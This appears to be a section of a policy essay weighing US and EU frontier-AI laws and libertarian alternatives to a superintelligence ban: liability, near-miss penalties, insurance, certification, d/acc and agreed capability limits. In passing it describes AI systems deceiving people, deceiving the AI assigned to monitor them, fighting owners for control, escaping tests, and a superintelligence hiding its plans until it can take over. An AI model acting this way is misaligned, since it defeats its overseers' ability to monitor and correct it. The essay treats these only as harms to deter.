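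Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican, would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. They think the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

A law drafted this way would answer the complaints about vagueness and about today's models, but it would leave some dangers unaddressed. Employees might approve whatever the AI proposed, and a thief who copied a model could use it to automate research without oversight.

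Narrow definitions can also miss the event that prompted a law. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

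Schlangen's most basic complaint is that the bill bans systems for what they could do. Redrafting can't answer this complaint, because any law that stops people from building superintelligence has to act before the harm. Rothbard's followers would reject the skinny bill as firmly as the long one. But a libertarian who accepts Nozick's distinction could support a ban on starting a process that might escape human control and still oppose a ban on possessing a model that someone can switch off.

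### Milder laws and bills

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union's AI Act applies to anyone who sells a general-purpose model in Europe. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's as the first state law to require yearly independent audits. Three bills in Congress would go further:

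| Measure | Who must comply | What they must do | Permission first? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
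| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Much the same, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties normally starting at 10²⁵ operations | Document all models; test the largest, reduce serious risks and report incidents | No, but makers must notify the European Commission of the largest models | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
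| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Assess risks, publish reports on models, undergo independent audits, report incidents | No, but the government could block a dangerous model | Introduced in July 2026; its Democratic co-author is revising it |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Admit government evaluators, meet federal safety standards, report incidents | In part: models must meet the standards, and the government could block release | Draft |
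| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Submit models to independent evaluation | Yes, before release | Introduced on 3 December 2026 |

The penalties are far lighter than the ban's. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that both laws fully cover, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw the model. The SAFE AI Act would add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR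 Acts, a developer would probably fear losing a release much more than a fine.

Mowshowitz has said the FRONTIER Act has a licensing scheme for the very largest companies. Hashim and colleagues say that only the MONITOR Act has a full licensing system. They call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Two other proposals would require permission. The American AI Security Act, by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 at most, to examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks and weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it if the agency missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Representative Pramila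 Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, so far only a framework, would license whole companies. Any AI company worth at least $1 billion would need the approval of Congress to operate and would have to renew its charter after ten years, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports.

### How far each objection reaches

The objections differ a good deal in how many of these measures they cover:

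| Objection | Disclosure and audits | Power to block a model | Licensing | The superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights, in Rothbard's strict form | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Vagueness | Hardly | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Officials know too little | Hardly | Partly | Fully | Fully |
| Surveillance of ordinary people | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Fully |
| Deaths from delay | Hardly | Partly | Partly | Fully |

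Only the strict rights argument applies equally to every measure. Under that argument, fining a company $1 million for not publishing a safety plan is as unjust in principle as dissolving the company. Libertarians who allow force against serious danger can accept a duty to disclose test results much more easily than a ban, since requiring disclosure uses little force and the results help show whether more force would be justified.

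The fear of a surveillance state hardly applies to disclosure laws. California's officials can read a company's safety plan without looking at anyone's computer. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the act covers only a handful of companies. Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would watch those companies much more closely, but they would do so inside the companies' offices. But the ban covers possession, so it could eventually require the monitoring of home computers that critics of a lasting treaty fear.

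Hayek's objection applies more strongly the more a law relies on officials' judgment. Officials enforcing SB 53 mainly need to know whether a company published a plan and reported its accidents. Officials refusing a licence under the MONITOR Act must decide that a model is too dangerous to release, and they will usually be tempted to refuse when in doubt. The American AI Security Act limits that temptation, because an agency that does nothing for 60 days can no longer stop the release. Judge Fletcher faulted the encryption rules partly for lacking such a deadline.

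The comparison with unregulated AI can be misleading, though. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. If Ball is right that this approach already amounts to licensing, a libertarian who opposes the Act may be favoring informal licensing over licensing set out in law.

Public choice arguments are strongest against the National AI Charter Act, because Congress would have to vote on individual companies. American states once chartered banks this way, and would-be bankers courted and sometimes bribed legislators. New York ended the practice in 1838 by letting anyone who met set conditions open a bank. The arguments are weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose revenue thresholds spare small competitors the cost of complying. The thresholds could still discourage a company from growing past $500 million in revenue,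 but few companies would give up further growth to avoid publishing a safety plan.

Transhumanists have little reason to oppose disclosure, which delays nothing important. Even a review before public release may not slow research much, because the developer can keep using the model internally and start on the next one. The SAFE AI Act could slow research more, because its evaluators would also test models before companies used them internally, and those companies now rely on their newest models for research. A delay of weeks might still be worthwhile if the tests found a serious danger, whereas a permanent ban would give up the benefits of superintelligence altogether.

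### Federal override of state laws

Many opponents of AI regulation want a federal law that would preempt, or override, state rules on AI. Preemption is awkward for libertarians, who usually prefer power to be divided, but some free-market analysts support it. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer defended his "learning period", a moratorium on most new state AI rules, by warning of a "Sacramento Effect", in which California's mandates affect developers across the country. He cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from imposing special taxes on internet access. Under his moratorium, states could still pass laws that treated AI like any other technology, if those laws did not interfere with interstate commerce.

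A libertarian can defend a bare moratorium as a reduction in state force, since it restrains state legislatures and imposes no duty on anyone else. It would also protect developers in Texas from rules made by California legislators they cannot vote for. The burden of complying with state laws could be heavy. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group estimates that federal override would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on his own assumptions.

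Congress has moved steadily away from the idea:

| Date | Proposal or event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| December 2025 | President Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
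| June 2026 | A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state rules for three years |
| July 2026 | Their FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on audits, incident reports and transparency about risk |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws |

Trahan's revision would let states demand more of developers than federal law does. None of the three main frontier AI bills would now override a stronger state law. Anthropic's private draft would still override some of these laws (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

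Federalists reply that if fifty states try different rules, people can compare the results, companies can leave states with bad laws, and one mistake does not bind the whole country. This is Hayek's discovery procedure applied to legislation. Celeste Maloy, the Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, wants to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. However, libertarians should be wary of the best-known statement of the idea, because Justice Louis Brandeis made it while defending an Oklahoma law that stopped a man from selling ice without a licence. In his dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), he wrote that a state may serve as a "laboratory" for experiments.

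A federal floor also preserves only part of the competition between states that libertarians value in federalism. California could be stricter than Congress, but Montana could not attract developers by being more lenient, despite its right-to-compute law. Competition between states also works poorly when the danger crosses their borders, as Yudkowsky argues about countries. Cross-border danger is a reason for national action on superintelligence, but a weak reason to override state laws on ordinary harms such as fraud or deepfakes, which a state can often deal with by itself.

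Federal override of state laws also looks different when the other party controls Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. If the moratorium had passed in 2025, the states would have lost much of their power over AI for a decade, but the new majority could still have regulated it nationally. President Trump could veto those rules, but his term ends in January 2029, and the moratorium would have lasted until the mid-2030s.

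## Liability, insurance and defence as substitutes for bans

Many people who oppose a ban on superintelligence still want AI developers to pay for the harm they cause. Max More prefers liability to restrictions imposed in advance, and Thierer relies on it in his case for permissionless innovation. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

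Suppose a company worth $500 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But if the disaster happens, victims can collect at most $500 billion, so the company's expected payment is only $5 billion. If the model would earn $20 billion, releasing it is profitable even though the expected damage is five times what it would earn. The owners may have other reasons to be careful, such as wanting to stay alive, but liability law adds little to them.

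### Penalties for near misses

In *Foom Liability* ("foom" is slang for an AI's sudden, enormous self-improvement), Robin Hanson proposes strict liability for certain harms from AI, because nobody can yet judge how much care is enough. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. The rule already applies to people who use dynamite or keep tigers, while drivers usually pay for an accident only if they were careless.

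He would also add punitive damages, which exceed the victims' losses, when an accident resembled part of an AI takeover. He reasons that for every AI that kills everyone there should be many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. If near misses are expensive, companies will try to avoid them and so make the worst case less likely too. His formula for the damages is

D = (M + H) × F^N.

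H is the victims' loss, M is a fixed sum and F is a multiplier greater than 1. N is how many of these eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property.

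Hanson leaves M and F for others to choose. If M is $10 million and F is 3, an AI agent that steals $5 million by deception meets three of the eight conditions, and its owner owes ($5 million + $10 million) × 3³, or $405 million. If all eight conditions contributed, the owner would owe about $98 billion. Hanson later suggested paying part of the money to a much wider group than the victims, presumably so that victims do not profit from the theft. Yudkowsky said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

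Tort law lets people sue over injuries and damage, and in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes basing the penalty on an estimate of the risk. He imagines an AI that runs a drug trial and tricks 100 people into taking part, while also deceiving the AI assigned to monitor it. Each participant suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant therefore receives an equal share of that sum, $20 million, on top of compensation for the harm.

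That penalty is large enough only if using such a system always ends in a lawsuit like this one. If it does so one time in ten, the company expects to pay a tenth of the penalty, so the court would have to charge $20 billion instead of $2 billion.

The same problem limits what a near-miss penalty can do to the $500 billion company. To make it take the missing $95 billion into account, the penalty has to be $95 billion divided by the chance of a near miss:

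| Chance of a near miss | Penalty needed | Company's expected payment | Expected damage ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $190 billion | $100 billion | None |
| 19% | $500 billion | $100 billion | None |
| 10% | $950 billion | $55 billion | 45% |
| 2% | $4.75 trillion | $15 billion | 85% |

(The expected payment includes the $5 billion for the disaster, and the calculation assumes that no model causes both a near miss and a disaster.) At 10% or below, the penalty exceeds the company's value. The scheme therefore works fully only if near misses are at least 19 times as likely as the disaster.

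Weil accepts that his plan works badly if near misses are rare, and that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may do little to prevent large ones. A company might train a model until it stopped misbehaving in ways anyone noticed. The Hugging Face breach shows that some current systems don't wait until they are sure to succeed, but a superintelligence capable of taking over might wait, leaving no near miss to punish.

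American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change that rule, but in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation, so a new statute might not be enough.

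Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury is helped by having seen how the system failed. That is a real advantage over a regulator who must decide beforehand, but experts would still disagree, and the penalty would depend heavily on which of them the jury believed.

### Compulsory insurance

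Hanson and Weil would both require developers to carry insurance. In Weil's version, the required coverage increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer who can't buy a policy or raise enough capital to go without one would not be allowed to deploy the model. Developers would pay for the risk before anyone was hurt, and insurers would have their own money at stake when they judged a model's safety.

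If the $500 billion company had to insure the full $10 trillion of damage, a fair premium for a 1% yearly risk would be $100 billion a year, and the company could no longer ignore any of the damage. But no insurer could pay a $10 trillion claim, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, have less than $1 trillion of capital between them.

A reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, suggests requiring the most ambitious labs to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author at first considered Hanson's scheme close to a total ban but later thought it a modest improvement on one. For the $500 billion company, an extra $100 billion of cover would raise the expected payment only from $5 billion to $6 billion. The requirement would matter more for a small lab with few assets. In either case, the insurer would have a reason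 to study the danger.

Insurance can do more when it covers near-miss penalties. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, the company could pay $500 billion of the $950 billion penalty, and an insurer could cover the rest for a fair premium of $45 billion. The company would then face the whole $100 billion of expected damage. But this one policy could require nearly half of the reinsurers' capital, and California and some other states forbid companies to insure against punitive damages.

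None of these measures can properly charge a company for the risk of extinction, which is why Soares's apocalypse insurance pays people in advance. Near-miss penalties would also be imposed before the disaster, but they would be too large to pay. At $10 million per life, a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected cost of $800 trillion, or 1,600 times the value of the company. Requiring the company to insure against the full penalty would amount to a ban.

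Governments might also limit AI companies' liability, and the companies would have good reason to lobby for this. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear companies to buy insurance but limits how much they can owe, so the public bears the risk of damage above the limit. Weil opposes this model for AI because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, while nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

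### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that lawsuits are a bad way to deal with the misuse of AI. He compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners do not have to compensate victims of phone fraud. He also imagines a world of apes where someone discovers a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. He argues that nobody would sell the water if the spring's owner had to pay for everything customers later did with their intelligence. Ball adds that juries have no special knowledge of AI, and that only about half the money from American tort cases reaches victims.

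He proposes this arrangement instead:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private bodies to set AI safety standards. They need technical expertise and independence from the industry.
2. Developers choose whether to join one of these bodies, which audits its members every year.
3. Nobody can sue a certified developer in tort over harm from other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
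4. If a body neglects its work, the commission can revoke its licence. Every developer it certified then loses the legal protection.

The last rule is Ball's answer to the fear that companies will all choose the most lenient certifier. A company that shared a certifier with a careless competitor could lose its own protection after the competitor's accident, which gives it a good reason to avoid a lax one. But if most of the industry used the same certifier, the commission might hesitate to expose all those companies to lawsuits at once.

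Ball would keep companies liable for their own use of their models, including when a model escapes from a test and harms outsiders. His plan could therefore coexist with near-miss penalties for escapes. He and Weil disagree about misuse. If terrorists used a certified model to make a biological weapon, Ball would protect the developer from liability unless it had been grossly careless, whereas Weil wants developers to pay for creating that risk. Ball suggests that legislators could end this protection above a certain level of damage, such as $500 million, which would reduce the disagreement.

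A California bill, SB 813, proposed a similar bargain. As first drafted, it exempted developers of certified AI from liability for personal injury and property damage except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected that immunity makes companies less careful and leaves injured people to bear losses that are not their fault. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom, hoped to become one of the few certifiers. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal. Fathom takes no money from AI labs, but a public choice economist would still point out that it was helping to write a law that would give it work.

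Legislators first weakened the immunity to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. They later dropped the presumption too, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The bill stalled in 2025 and became law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). It sets up a voluntary system of independent assessors, but the summary of the final version mentions no protection from lawsuits. Companies may still want an assessor's approval to impress customers, but they no longer have Ball's main incentive for joining.

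Connecticut has kept more of the bargain in which companies gain a legal advantage by passing an assessment. A pilot programme there begins in July 2027, according to the AI auditing company BABL AI, and will approve up to five assessors. Companies that pass will gain "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, Fathom says. The pilot should show whether this modest advantage is enough to attract developers.

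Free-market groups have been cautiously friendly to the idea. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised an earlier version of the bill for encouraging cooperation without heavy-handed regulation, but warned legislators not to set the standards or choose the certifiers too early. Certification has one advantage over liability in preventing extinction, because auditors look for danger before anyone is hurt. But protection from lawsuits is useless in a disaster that leaves no courts, and the company that most needs an audit may decline one.

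### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to make people harder to attack. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, preferably ones that work without a central authority. His examples include:

- air filters and ultraviolet lamps that stop diseases spreading indoors
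- software whose security a computer can prove mathematically
- systems that let the public add corrections to misleading posts.

Buterin argues that people who can easily defend themselves have less need of a powerful ruler to protect them. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people stay free of larger neighbours. Defensive measures such as air filters appeal to libertarians because people can adopt them without coercing anyone. Anthropic followed a similar policy when it limited access to its Mythos model to vetted defenders.

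The defensive approach is strongest against familiar dangers such as epidemics and hacking, though Huemer doubts that defence can keep up even there. A superintelligence could find weaknesses people had never considered, so good air filters and secure software might only gain them time.

Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) considers what to do if superintelligence arrives before the defences are ready. He favours liability first. If that is not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI machines would stop unless international bodies renewed their authorisation every week. These bodies could only authorise all the machines at once, so officials could not punish or spare individual companies. Even so, the law would have to make manufacturers build these controls into their chips, which involves far more state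 coercion than defences such as air filters.

### Training AI to respect liberty

In May 2026 Reason magazine's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* argued that developers should make AI more libertarian by building respect for liberty and human life into their models "at the deepest level". It agrees that government use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing is a threat, but argues that regulation or government control of AI is dangerous and counterproductive. Its proposal draws on Edward Snowden and the "cypherpunks", activists who promote encryption because they do not trust governments to keep their promises.

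Encryption protects people because officials cannot change the mathematics. A model's values are much less secure, since anyone with its weights can train it further. Developers also cannot yet instil values reliably, as OpenAI found with the deceptive GPT-6.1 Astra. A reliable method would reduce even the risk of extinction, because a superintelligence that truly respected people's rights would not kill them, but others want a ban because no such method exists yet.

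Reason also reports Snowden's view that people should always be able to override an AI system. That conflicts with the magazine's aim if the person overriding the system is an official who wants to spy on citizens. A developer could let citizens appeal against a model's decisions without letting officials cancel its refusals, but governments might not tolerate such a model. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on similar limits in a contract.

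### Agreed limits among the laboratories

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. Before crossing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Later limits could rise as safeguards improved.

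OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, so lower scores are better. A limit would be a score that no company's model may go below.

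According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who suggested the measure, admits that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity limit might therefore push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward and can make it more capable without improving its perplexity. A company could then obey the limit and still build a more dangerous model. OpenAI also proposes using other tests.

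The proposal does not say who would enforce the limits. An accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September is no stronger. Trump called it "morally binding", and it has no legal force, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Voluntary limits would take effect before a catastrophe, so they do not depend on courts surviving one. But they would fail if one capable developer refused to sign or secretly broke its promise.

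A contract is a familiar libertarian remedy for broken promises. Each company could deposit $10 billion with a neutral party and lose it if auditors found that the company had crossed the limit. However, US antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors, possibly including this one.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) explains that the case relies largely on the events of 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly approved. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.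 According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, they object only to rivals slowing down together, not to a company doing so by itself.

Public statements are weak evidence of a conspiracy. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without facts that suggest an agreement. A signed contract to stay below a capability limit would be evidence of one. Such a contract might be illegal even if its purpose were safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe work, and the Court rejected public safety as a reason to suppress competition.

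Competitors face much less antitrust risk when they jointly ask for a law than when they agree on limits among themselves, because the Supreme Court has generally protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961. Antitrust law may therefore encourage AI companies to seek compulsory limits instead of agreeing on voluntary ones. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety discussions. Altman says the companies do not need to wait for one.

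Libertarians can support the antitrust waiver more easily than almost any other AI policy, since it only removes a threat of state force. Rothbard opposed antitrust law altogether, because an agreement to sell less or build more slowly uses no force against anyone. Critics can fairly worry that four powerful companies would use safety talks to protect their profits. But a cap on the most capable models would be a poor way to run a cartel, because it would mainly hold back the leaders and let smaller rivals catch up.

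### Which substitutes are coercive

Most of these alternatives still depend on the state to some degree:

| Scheme | State force it needs |
|---|---|
| Strict liability and near-miss penalties | Courts that can seize a company's assets |
| Compulsory insurance | A prohibition on deploying certain models without cover |
| Private certification | Courts and a public licensing commission, though developers may stay out |
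| Defensive acceleration | None for private work; taxes for public funding; compulsory chip controls for Buterin's emergency pause |
| Training AI to respect liberty | None, unless a law requires it |
| Agreed limits | None for a promise; courts to enforce a contract |

Compulsory insurance is a prior restraint, and Weil admits that it is partly regulation. It differs from ordinary licensing because competing insurers, rather than an official, judge the model, and they risk their own money. This weakens Hayek's objection, but a developer that no insurer will cover is in the same position as one without a licence.

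Liability is also hard to enforce across borders, since, as Weil notes, American courts cannot easily collect damages from a foreign developer. He would like the United States and China to enforce each other's judgments by treaty. That would be much less intrusive than inspecting every data centre, but it would still require governments to cooperate.

Strict libertarians can accept part of Hanson's plan. Rothbard favoured strict liability over negligence, provided the victim proved who had caused the harm. But he also held that punishment must be proportionate to the crime, so a thief should return what he took and lose about as much again. Almost all of Weil's $20 million penalty for a $100,000 injury is a charge for a catastrophe that never happened. Anyone who denies that creating a risk is aggression must reject that charge as well as the ban.
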